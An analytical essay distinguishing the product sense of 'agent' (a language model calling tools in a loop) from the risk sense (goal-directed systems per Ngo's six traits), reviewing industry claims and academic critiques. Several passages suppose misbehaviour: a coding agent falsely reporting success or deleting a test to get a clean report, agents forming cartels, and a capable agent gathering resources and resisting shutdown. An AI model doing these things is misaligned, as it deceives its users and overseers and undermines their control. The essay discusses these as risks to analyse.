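# What "agent" means in the AI industry and in arguments about AI risk

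## Two meanings of the word agent

The word *agent* has two established meanings in discussions of artificial intelligence. In the product sense, used by software companies, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result, until it finishes an assigned task or stops. In the risk sense, used in arguments about AI catastrophe, an agent is a system that steers toward the same outcomes across contexts, over long periods and despite obstacles. A company that sells an agent in the product sense may also have built one in the risk sense without meaning to. Whether it has depends on how the model behaves, and the product's name is not evidence either way.

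### A coding agent fixes a test

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its developer documentation Anthropic goes through a short job turn by turn. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". (A test is a small program that checks whether another piece of code behaves as it should; auth.ts, to go by its name, is the code that handles logins.)

The underlying model, Claude, is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or run a program itself. It can write a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs, and the software around the model carries out the request. This software is called the scaffold, though many engineers call it the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and prompts, and runs it in a loop. Before the loop begins, the scaffold gives the model text that includes standing instructions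 (the system prompt) and a description of every available tool, followed by the programmer's sentence.

1. The model requests Bash, a tool that runs commands, with the command that starts the tests. The scaffold runs it and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. The scaffold returns the contents of both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts, then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
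4. The model writes one sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug, and requests no tool.

That last reply ends the run because it contains no tool request. The scaffold keeps calling the model until it gets such a reply, and nothing in the loop checks whether the bug is gone. The model's output therefore determines when the run ends, and a false report of success with no tool request after the second step would have ended it the same way.

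A developer can stop the loop from outside by capping the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have ended this job before the edit. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in serious use, because a vague prompt such as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop going for a long time. Developers can also block particular tools. If the model calls a blocked tool, it receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

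Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same machinery in Codex, the coding agent of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He explains that each request Codex sends to the model is stateless, which matters a good deal for the question of goals. The scaffold adds the latest tool result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again, so the model's only record of its last step is the text, or in some cases an encrypted record of its earlier reasoning, that the scaffold sends back. The conversation therefore grows with every call, and a single job may involve hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only so much at once, an amount that engineers call its context window. When the conversation gets too long, both companies' scaffolds compact it, which means replacing the older part with something shorter.

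Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request. Losing instructions this way is one possible cause of goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned goal during a long run.

A session is one run of a model on one task, from the first prompt until the run stops. When a user returns to a finished session, the scaffold restores the earlier conversation. A new session starts without that conversation.

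### How companies and developers define the product

Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reports having avoided the word for about two years. Willison is a software developer who blogs about language models, and he had gone as far as asking people on Twitter what they took an agent to be. He got 211 definitions, which he had Google's Gemini model sort into 13 groups. By September 2025 he thought that engineers, at least, had converged, and he settled on this: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

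Willison explains that the word "goal" in that sentence is there to show that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left it out because in many products one model now sets the goal for another, as when a coding agent hands part of a job to a subagent. In both cases the goal comes from outside the model that receives it. Near the end of the post, while arguing that software can't take responsibility for its work, he remarks in passing that people can form goals and intentions of their own and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". This is a substantive claim about what goes on in the models, but he doesn't offer evidence for it, and his definition neither implies it nor rules it out.

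Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, instead separates agents from workflows by who decides the next step. In a workflow, a programmer has written the sequence in advance. For example, one call to the model drafts marketing copy and a second call translates it. In an agent, the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. The auth.ts job could run either way. In a workflow, ordinary code would run the tests, paste the failures into a prompt, ask the model for a corrected file, and run the tests again. The model would choose only the wording of the correction. An agent might decide to read a third file first, or to run only one of the tests. Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and they warn of higher costs and of errors that compound during the run.

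OpenAI has published several definitions, and they don't quite agree. *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes simple chatbots, models that answer once, and any other application in which the language model does not control how the work proceeds. The requirement that the model control the work is close to Anthropic's. *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* defines an agent as a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within guardrails that people set. *Building agents*, which is for developers, describes one as an AI system with instructions, guardrails, and tools for acting on the user's behalf.

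A fixed pipeline that sorts incoming complaints with a language model and then emails a refund form counts as an agent under the wording for developers, since it has instructions, may well have guardrails, and takes action for somebody. Under the practical guide it isn't an agent, because the model never controls the sequence, and Anthropic would call it a workflow. Willison criticizes OpenAI in particular for this sort of inconsistency. He points out that the company also sells a feature named "ChatGPT agent", which operates a web browser, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, likes to describe agents as AI systems that do work for people independently.

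Academics have started to use the engineers' meaning in textbooks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an equation, in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. Its general definition of an agent requires slightly more than Willison's, because the agent must use feedback from the world to adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions. The coding agent does this within a session as text accumulates in its context, but the basic loop doesn't change the model itself.

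All of these definitions describe how the system runs, but none covers what the model would do if the prompt changed, or whether it has goals that outlast the session. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide from Anthropic, comes closest when it credits agents with the ability to "maintain persistence toward goal completion". The phrase appears alongside recovery from errors and means roughly that the agent doesn't give up when a command fails. A reader who knows the word "agent" from the risk literature could easily think it means that the system has lasting goals.

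### Older definitions, and the thermostat

Computer scientists were arguing over the word "agent" long before language models. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) worried that it might become a "noise" term, used so freely that it no longer conveyed anything. Under their weak notion, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct intervention by others (autonomy), communicates with other agents or people (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). Their strong notion adds that the designers conceive of the system, or build it, in terms usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

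Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of 1995 has a much wider definition, on which an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noticed how little this excludes. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. (Russell and Norvig might not have minded. They meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, and said that it was no way of dividing the world into agents and everything else.)

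Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of "agent" that excluded some programs. Theirs requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later through its actions. A payroll program doesn't qualify because it runs once and then lies idle, and its output doesn't normally change its later input. A thermostat meets the definition because it reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the resulting temperature. They accepted this, remarking that any definition gives strange results at its extremes.

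The thermostat counts as an agent because Franklin and Graesser's paper treats an agenda as a system's "own" even if somebody else designed it in, so the setting on the dial is enough. By that standard the coding agent is also an agent, and a clearer case than the payroll program, because its edit to auth.ts changes what the next test run shows. Franklin and Graesser observed thirty years earlier that a software agent, once started, typically runs "until it decides not to", which also describes how the coding agent stops.

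They also observed that in ordinary English an agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in place of another person with that person's permission, like an estate agent. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" uses the second meaning. The risk literature requires only the first, but adds a great deal to it.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, accuses the industry of relabelling an old idea. He argues that the perceive-think-act cycle of the 1990s textbooks already covers what companies now sell as agentic AI, and that those textbooks already sorted agents by sophistication, from simple reflex systems that map a perception straight to an action up to systems that plan, weigh outcomes and learn. His history seems right. It also means that a listener who hears a system called an agent, in either the old academic sense or the current commercial one, learns very little about whether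 to worry.

### The risk sense and its six traits

The problem with the thermostat applies more generally. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants current passed. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because anyone who knows how a switch works has a simpler account.

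Mathematical definitions of agency run into the same problem. A common one treats an agent as a maximiser of expected utility, meaning that a function assigns a number to each outcome and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, objects that practically any behaviour fits this description for some choice of function. If the function gives 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else, the light switch is a perfect maximiser. Calling a system a utility maximiser therefore doesn't narrow down what it might do.

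Ngo, an AI safety researcher, concluded that a useful definition has to describe the system's thinking as well as its behaviour. He proposed six traits of a goal-directed agent.

- **Self-awareness.** The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained on impersonal data could lack this. It might have a sophisticated picture of physics, or of human affairs, in which neither it nor its outputs appear.
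- **Planning.** It considers a wide range of possible courses of action, long ones included. A question-answering system might lack the trait by only ever considering plans of the form "solve this sub-problem, then that one".
- **Consequentialism.** It chooses among plans by the value of the outcomes they would produce. People are only partly like this, because they also keep to rules whatever the outcome.
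- **Scale.** Its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future. A system that lacks scale ignores whatever happens outside its small patch.
- **Coherence.** It is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. A person torn between impulse and considered judgement has less of this, and so does a committee whose members want different things. (Other writers use the word for acting as if guided by one consistent set of preferences, which comes to much the same.)
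- **Flexibility.** It adapts its plans as circumstances change. Without this it goes on with a routine that has stopped making sense, as some insects do.

Each trait is a spectrum, and a system can have a lot of one and none of another. In Ngo's examples, a calculator probably has none of the six, a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it sends drivers around traffic, and most animals have several of the traits to some degree. The traditional picture of artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as broadly capable as a person, has all six. Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it can be used to describe a system's goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuing some goal explains its behaviour, without a yes-or-no answer.

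The traits describe how a system pursues a goal. The arguments about risk also depend on where the goal comes from and whether it is final or instrumental. A system pursues a final goal as an end in itself and an instrumental goal only as a means to another goal. In the auth.ts job, reading the test file was instrumental to getting the tests to pass.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If the thesis holds, one can have reason to worry about a powerful system without knowing its final goals. Ngo stresses, however, that the thesis implies danger only from systems whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from such means, and which would pursue those goals even to extreme results.

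Ngo distinguished what a system was selected or designed to do well from what the system itself wants. Insects maintain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and no insect needs to have the society in mind. He thought the game-playing programs of the time were probably similar, in that they could win without understanding what winning was.

Language models that take instructions require a further distinction between assigned goals and goals of their own. A model pursues an assigned goal because a prompt or a user set it, and a new prompt can replace it. A goal of the model's own comes from training and persists when the prompt changes. The general method for telling them apart is to change the prompt and look for what stays the same in the model's behavior. "Fix the failing tests" is an assigned goal. If training had rewarded passing tests so heavily that the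 model rewrote the code even when a user asked it only to describe why a test fails, that would be some sign of a goal of its own.

Obedience is an awkward case for the definition just given. A model that reliably does whatever the current prompt asks keeps that disposition however the prompt changes, so "do what the user asks" could count as a goal of its own. This is a good reason not to treat "goal of its own" as a synonym for danger. Ngo makes the related point that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence over them.

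### Where the coding agent falls

How fully the coding agent meets the risk sense of "agent" depends partly on its design and partly on what the model learned in training, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

On **consequentialism**, it clearly rates at least as high as the satellite navigator, because it ran the tests, changed the code and ran the tests again, and another failure would have affected its next step. We can't tell from the design which outcome, if any, the model was choosing by. The same four turns could come from a system that aims at working logins, one that aims at a clean test report, or one that has no aim in any interesting sense and produces the sort of steps programmers usually take. These systems would behave differently only in unusual situations, for instance when the quickest way to a clean report is to delete the test.

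**Planning** is partly visible. Bolin's list of Codex's tools includes one that the model uses to write and update a plan for the task, so anybody can read the plan. Ngo's trait also involves comparing many possible courses of action, some of them long. The loop doesn't require this, and a model could finish the auth.ts job by choosing one sensible step at a time. We would need evidence to know whether it does more on a harder task.

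The design gives the model some of the information it needs for **self-awareness**. Codex includes in the prompt a description of the folder and command line in which the agent is working, the folders it may write to, its network access, and when it must ask the user for permission. Ngo's imagined physics model would have no such information about its own situation. Strategic awareness is a much more advanced form of self-awareness than using this information to find the right folder. It requires a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining or losing power over people and resources would do, which a list of file permissions can't provide.

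The two senses of *agent* seem to differ most on **scale**. The assigned goal concerned a single file, and a limit on turns or spending can end the session at any point. Researchers do measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. But a long task can still be narrow. An agent that spends the equivalent of a working week repairing one program may give no weight to anything beyond that program. Scale in Ngo's sense depends on which effects an agent considers when it chooses, and that takes a different kind of test. Ngo also expected that goals learned on small training tasks might generalise to larger ones, so a modest prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent's goal is equally limited.

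The basic loop supports **coherence** within a session but does almost nothing to support it across sessions. Within a session, the model sees the whole conversation or a compacted version of it, which keeps it on the task, though compaction may weaken this effect. Across sessions, one user can ask the model to strengthen a login check while another asks it to remove one, and the two runs share no memory unless somebody has arranged it with saved files or a resumed conversation. If separate runs do tend toward the same outcome, which the loop neither causes nor rules out, the most likely cause is the trained model they share.

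The remaining property is **flexibility**, which the loop is designed to provide. The model sees each result before it makes its next request, so it can drop an approach that failed. The obstacle may be a missing file, in which case persistence is what the customer wants, or a tool that the developer has blocked on purpose. Anthropic says that when a tool is blocked, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. These two responses have quite different implications for the risk sense of "agent", and the loop permits both.

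## How claims that agents have arrived mix the two meanings

In January 2025 the heads of two leading AI companies said that agents had arrived or soon would, and sellers, consultants and journalists have repeated the claim since. Their evidence is nearly always about agents in the product sense, but some of their conclusions follow only if those products are also agents in the risk sense.

### The claims and the evidence behind them

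The best-known forecast is in *Reflections*, a blog post of 6 January 2025, in which OpenAI's chief executive wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). He put "join the workforce" in quotation marks himself, and he offered the forecast as a belief, without evidence.

A month later he asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He wrote that it would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be surprisingly bad at some things. By June he thought 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and gave computer code as his example. All of these claims use "agent" in the product sense. So does his conclusion, because a tool that needs a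 lot of supervision can still change what a company produces. Only his image of a worker joining a workforce suggests anything beyond the product sense.

Some reporters attributed stronger claims to Altman than he had made. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) said he believed agents capable of "setting goals" were closer than ever, and eWeek (2025) said he had written that agents would carry out tasks "without human intervention". Neither claim is in *Reflections*. If "setting goals" means more than choosing sub-goals for a task somebody assigned, an agent that does so would be a large step toward the risk sense, and NDTV's readers had reason to think that the head of OpenAI expected one within the year.

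Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke on the same day at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas. Seipel (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*, quotes him as saying that "the age of AI Agentics is here". Huang called agents "the new digital workforce" and said every company's IT department would become the agents' HR department. Quartz reported that animated versions of Huang in different outfits appeared on stage as a customer service worker, a coder and a research assistant. The company's own summary, NVIDIA (2025), lists templates for turning a PDF into a podcast and for searching and summarising video, as well as software that developers could use to build agents for customer support, fraud detection and supply chains.

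These are agents in the product sense at most. Turning a PDF into a podcast sounds more like what Anthropic calls a workflow. HR departments exist because workers bring their own aims to the job and keep them from one assignment to the next, and nothing Nvidia launched was evidence that its agents do the same.

In November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Boston Consulting Group published a report with MIT Sloan Management Review, based on a survey of more than 2,000 executives. TRT World quotes them describing agentic AI as systems that "plan, act, and learn on their own" and increasingly "behave like autonomous teammates". They also wrote that these systems are more than "assistants waiting for instructions", although a coding agent does nothing until a person or another program gives it instructions. A survey of executives is good evidence of what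 companies buy and what managers think of it, but poor evidence that a system learns on its own. A teammate who learns remembers earlier mistakes, whereas the model in the basic loop starts each new session without the earlier conversation.

By late 2026, writers were reporting the arrival of agents that others had forecast. In the year-end review *AI in 2026*, Shivam (2026) wrote that AI had moved "beyond generating responses to taking action". The products he lists include an OpenAI service for building agents that operate software through its ordinary interface, Google features that order food and book rides, and Muse, a personal agent from Meta with its own browser. The Business Times' opinion article *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes AI "acting on our behalf" to get refunds, complete tedious forms and buy things at half price. These examples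 support both claims well, because both claims are about agents in the product sense. Software that gets someone a refund is an agent in the way an estate agent is, because it works toward another person's goal.

Tim Chang, a vice president at the technology company Thales, went further in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), arguing that agents are now part of the workforce and that companies have to adapt to "all of these new digital employees". When another executive in the same article listed what companies actually use, he named software development and customer support chatbots, though agents were supposed to have moved beyond chatbots. Not everyone agrees that agents have arrived. On 28 November 2026, nearly two years after Huang's speech, Miley's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* (2026) still presented autonomous agents as a "coming wave".

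Others have said that agents are late. A year after Altman's forecast, the computer scientist Cal Newport assumed it had failed when he titled a piece *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* He recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had promised that ChatGPT would do things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already objected to talk of a "year of agents" in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be the decade of agents. He meant something you could hire like an intern, and he thought current systems fell short, partly because they couldn't remember what people told them.

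Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reorganised the company in the expectation that AI agents would improve quickly. The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026) carries Reuters' account of a staff meeting on 2 July. Executives had planned the restructuring in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code. In May, Meta laid off about 10 percent of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. At the July meeting, Zuckerberg told employees that agentic development over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He still expected larger benefits within three to six months. Meta released Muse in September.

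Newport, Karpathy and Zuckerberg were all judging how much useful work the product does. Their disappointment is evidence against the more ambitious forecasts about companies' output. It isn't evidence about whether the models have goals, since an agent could be good or bad at booking hotels whether or not it has goals of its own.

### Four inferences

People draw opposite conclusions from the news that agents have arrived, and several of their arguments make the same mistake. Each uses a word with one meaning in one premise and a different meaning in another, so the premises don't connect. Philosophers call this equivocation. Such an argument doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

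A seller's version appears in iDNES.cz's *„AI nechodí na oběd a za hodinu pracuje*, a Czech interview with a man whose team builds software for large companies. A chatbot is an adviser, he explains, and an automation is an assembly line, but an agent is a colleague. You describe the task as you would to a new employee. The agent asks questions, proposes a plan and carries it out, if necessary for hours while you are away. In outline:

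1. This product is an agent, because it calls tools in a loop until the task is done.
2. An agent works independently, as a colleague does.
3. So the product can do a colleague's job without supervision.

"Agent" has the product sense in line 1. Line 2 is true only of a system with more of the traits in the risk sense, because a colleague keeps the purpose of a job in mind from week to week and carries on when the instructions run out. "Independently" also changes meaning. The loop is independent in that nobody has to press a key between steps, but somebody may still have to check the result. The seller himself says that when AI "doesn't work" for somebody, a better description of the task solves the problem nine times out of ten. That is probably good advice, but it suggests a system that depends heavily on its prompt. He may be right that customers can leave his agents alone for hours,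 but showing this would take records of unattended runs, not just the existence of the loop.

Somebody who knows the risk literature can make the opposite substitution and become alarmed:

1. According to the arguments about AI risk, a capable agent would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off.
2. Companies now run agents by the thousand.
3. So companies now run the systems that the risk arguments describe.

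Line 1 uses the risk sense of "agent", and line 2 uses the product sense. Thomas Dietterich, a professor emeritus at Oregon State University who has worked on AI assistants for decades, told TRT World that one can imagine thousands or millions of agents forming coalitions, and he wondered whether they could form cartels. That possibility is reasonable to study, but a cartel needs members that hold to a shared aim over many transactions, and calling a refund tool an agent doesn't give it that ability. The alarmed conclusion could still be true if training had given the underlying model goals of its own, but the model would then have those goals in an ordinary chat window too, with fewer means of acting on them.

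The same news reassures other people:

1. The risk arguments predict that agents will do enormous harm.
2. Agents have been on sale since 2025, and mostly they write code, fill in forms and chase refunds.
3. So the risk arguments are wrong.

"Agent" again changes from the risk sense to the product sense between the first two lines. This argument would be weak even if the word had kept one meaning. The classical arguments concern systems able to gain power and keep it, and a much less capable system with bad goals might behave well because misbehaving would not work. Line 2 may also be too reassuring. Arvind Parthasarathi, founder of the company CYGNVS, told IT Brew that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes".

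The alarmed reader and the reassured reader both rely on a premise that has not been established, that the agents on sale are also agents in the risk sense. If it were established, the alarmed conclusion would follow for any sufficiently capable product. The reassured reader would also have real evidence, since systems of the feared kind would have been in use for some time without catastrophe, though that evidence would be limited by how capable those systems were.

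A fourth person looks at the models and sees nothing there that could pursue a goal. Willison's passing remark that AI agents can't form goals or intentions of their own points in this direction, and the full argument would be:

1. Language models don't want anything.
2. Only a system that wants things pursues goals.
3. So nobody should expect AI to pursue goals.

The meaning of "want" changes between lines 1 and 2. Line 1 is plausible if wanting means felt desire or restlessness, since a model without a prompt produces nothing and gives no sign of minding. Line 2 is plausible only if wanting an outcome means acting in ways that tend to bring it about and adjusting when something gets in the way. A coding agent arguably wants the tests to pass in this second sense, for the length of a session, and the risk arguments depend only on this sense. On the other side of the debate, the AI safety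 researcher Paul Christiano has objected that an argument that skill at long tasks brings wanting with it also equivocates on "wanting". Line 3 also extends the claim from today's language models to AI in general. A narrower conclusion, that language models pursue only the goals somebody assigns them, may well be true, and experimenters can test it.

### Why the ambiguity lasts

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the confusion between the two meanings persists because it is useful. A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings, which is common and mostly harmless. They call polysemy strategic when speakers or institutions benefit from keeping more than one meaning in use. The idea draws on work in the philosophy of language about insinuation, in which a speaker explicitly says something unobjectionable, lets the audience infer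 something riskier, and can later deny having meant it.

They coin the word *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight", for the version they find in AI. It means using a word with a technical definition in a way that evokes the word's familiar meaning, while keeping the technical definition to fall back on. "Agent" is one of their examples. They quote Google describing agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to decide, learn and adapt. They argue that a developer, when pressed, can retreat to the much smaller claim that the system is only a loop of model and tool calls. Which meaning applies matters when something goes wrong, because people usually hold an agent in the everyday sense responsible for its actions.

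LaCroix and colleagues then describe who benefits from such a word. It makes an academic paper look new and can help a company distinguish its product from a rival's. Investors take it as a promise of growth. Journalists can reasonably adopt a term that researchers already use. Their headlines make it familiar to the public, and companies then use it again in their marketing.

The history of the adjective "agentic" fits this account. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who helped popularise the word, wrote in June 2024 that it made him more likely to read an article, because the article was "less likely to be marketing fluff". Seventeen months later, TRT World reported that the word was appearing in marketing pitches and on T-shirts. Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor who has studied agents for three decades, said its sudden popularity amused him.

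The theory is hard to test. Its proponents require only that the misleading effect be foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anybody intend it. That is realistic, but nearly any popular technical term would qualify. Their discussion of "agent" also documents only half of the pattern. It includes Google's expansive description and some excited headlines, but no case of a company retreating to the narrow definition when challenged. Altman doesn't fit the pattern well, because he volunteered the modest description a month after the grand phrase. The proponents also come close to the fourth inference when they conclude that agentic AI is a new label and not new agency because the loop is an old architecture. The loop is old, but the trained model inside it is new, and they discuss the model mainly to say that people can mistake its random outputs for spontaneity.

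A cruder source of confusion is agent-washing, the marketing of products as agentic although they lack autonomous capabilities. IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent* reports that some software companies have rebranded products this way. The typical case is an app that follows a script, which by Anthropic's definition isn't an agent even in the product sense. Dietterich similarly complains about companies that apply "agentic" to "any action a computer might do", including looking something up on the web. It's unclear how common agent-washing is. In the IT Brew article, GoDaddy executive Gourav Pani said he hadn't come across it himself and expected customers to punish it.

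Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of Trulioo, uses *Star Wars* to explain what counts as a real agent. R2-D2 qualifies because it receives a mission, makes a plan and overcomes the obstacles in its way, whereas C-3PO's interpreting doesn't make it an agent. Lonas wants some autonomy because he is paying for it, but he also worries about what will keep it within limits. His test would rule out a scripted app because it requires flexibility in the face of obstacles. That flexibility is also part of the risk sense, so honest labelling wouldn't by itself keep the two meanings apart. Researchers have proposed redefining the word, but the rewards for leaving it vague will make any new definition harder to establish.

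### What the adoption surveys count

A survey by the consulting firm Deloitte offers numbers instead of an argument over words, but its published figures can't show what proportion of companies use agents. Deloitte questioned 501 executives, according to Inc. Russia. About 15 percent reported coordinated, large-scale use of several agents, another 43 percent were expanding their use, and 42 percent were testing a small number. These shares add up to 100 percent, so either Deloitte asked only companies that had agents or the published breakdown leaves the others out. In both cases, the figures describe only how far users have got.

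The answers also depend on what each executive calls an agent. A manager who has bought a scripted refund tool from an agent-washing supplier can report in good faith that the company uses agents. Deloitte's respondents say expansion is happening in low-risk, repetitive work that pays for itself quickly, such as customer support, IT and software development. That is useful to know about the product, but it doesn't show whether the systems have lasting goals, and such routine work offers few chances to find out.

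Some companies count agents as though they were staff. The seller in the iDNES.cz interview says the consulting firm McKinsey runs about 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees. He also cites Huang's forecast that within ten years Nvidia will have 75,000 people and 7.5 million agents, or a hundred per person. These totals have no natural unit, because a company might set up one agent per task, per customer or per employee. It can also start and stop agents at will. At the networking company Cisco, Inc. Russia reports, each manager has a budget for the text that agents process and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost.

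A count of agents can mislead in both directions about agents in the risk sense, because thousands of them may run on the same few trained models. If training had given one of those models a goal of its own, every agent built on it could share that goal. Running more sessions of a model that has no such goal wouldn't give it one.

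## The view that product agents are automated workflows

Several groups of researchers deny that today's products are agents in any demanding sense. They see a coding agent as automation, in which people supply the goal, memory and limits, and a language model fills in the steps. Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) make the case most fully in *Critique of Agent Model*. They want to establish where automation ends and agency begins, partly so that people can tell whether fears of AI escaping human control are justified.

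### Agentic and agentive systems

Xing and colleagues call a system *agentic* if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built, and *agentive* if its capabilities arise within the system itself. They compare systems on five dimensions (goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning) and argue that genuine agency requires all five to be internal. They say that the products rely on external scaffolding instead. They also propose a design, the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC), that would make all five internal. Comparing the GIC with the coding agent that fixed auth.ts shows roughly what such a product lacks by their standard.

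A GIC system would break a large *goal* into smaller ones. The coding agent does some of this too, but its overall goal is a sentence the programmer typed, and it lasts only until the session ends. A GIC system's *identity* would develop over time, whereas a developer can rewrite much of the coding agent's identity by editing the system prompt.

For *decision-making*, the GIC uses simulative reasoning, which relies on a separately trained world model to predict how the environment will respond to an action. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), the system proposes candidate actions, predicts their consequences with the world model, and picks the sequence with the most expected long-term progress toward the goal. Given auth.ts, it would predict the test results for several edits before making any of them. The coding agent may reason in text about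 what an edit would do, but it has no separate component for the prediction, and any planning ability it has came from fitting its training data. The paper also claims that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any existing method of choosing actions never makes the method worse, but it leaves the proof to a later manuscript.

*Self-regulation* means roughly a system's control over its own operation, such as how long to deliberate and when to stop. A GIC system would learn this control. The coding agent's model already ends the run itself, but the scaffold caps turns and spending, blocks certain tools and handles compaction.

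The gap is widest on *learning*. Downes (2026), who comments on new papers on his website, highlights a passage in which Xing and colleagues require learning to be "continuous and endogenous". The system would update its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from its experience in use, and would also train on sequences of events that it simulated with the world model. The coding agent's basic loop does neither, so anything it found out about auth.ts is lost when the session ends unless it was saved to a file.

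So the products do lack things that the GIC would have. The argument is weaker where it claims that their competence lies in engineered workflows. That is true of a scripted refund pipeline, but the loop that ran the auth.ts job contains nothing about logins or tests, and the job would probably fail if a developer put a much weaker model into the same scaffold. The skill of knowing which file to read next is in the trained model, so by Anthropic's definition this system isn't a workflow.

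The line between agentic and agentive is also shifting. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build these systems, describes how their focus has moved from writing prompts to organising context, then to controlling execution through the scaffold, and now toward training. Developers have recently begun to train models to verify their work and recover from errors, so some behaviour that scaffolds used to supply may now come from the model itself. When Deng posted *Critique of Agent Model* online, he wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves", and if the survey is right, developers have already started building such models.

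### Where philosophers put the threshold

A threshold account of agency gives the conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent at all. The usual accounts in philosophy require beliefs and desires, or even consciousness, and so rule out machines almost by definition. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) sought conditions that machines could in principle meet.

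They start from the idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It's up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. An electric door also interacts with its surroundings, but nothing is up to it. They argue that what is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its external environment. The agent's actions and goals change all three in turn.

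Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore require an agent's behaviour to be "authentic", meaning that it traces back to that particular system's own history. They consider self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system works for long periods without human feedback, generating hypotheses, designing experiments for a robot to carry out, and using the results to form new hypotheses. These laboratories have more independence than most office software, but they still lack the kind of autonomy van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mean, because people prescribed what the laboratories do.

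They concluded in 2024 that large language models were not yet agents. In reply to others who had suggested dropping thresholds and treating agency as a matter of degree, they argue that calling something an agent changes how people treat it. They say we rely on machines but trust agents, at least agents like us, and that if language models merely have some agent-like qualities, we should keep fail-safes in place. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't need the threshold, because people take precautions around agents too. A cat passes their test for agency, and in their own example its owner stops leaving mugs on the table.

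Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also disagree with Xing and colleagues about what would make a language model an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining two designs from 2023, one for simulated characters that keep a record of their experiences and the other for a system that plans chemistry experiments. Both designs attach memory or tools to a language model from outside. So on their account a good enough scaffold might turn a language model into an agent, while Xing and colleagues see the scaffolding as the problem.

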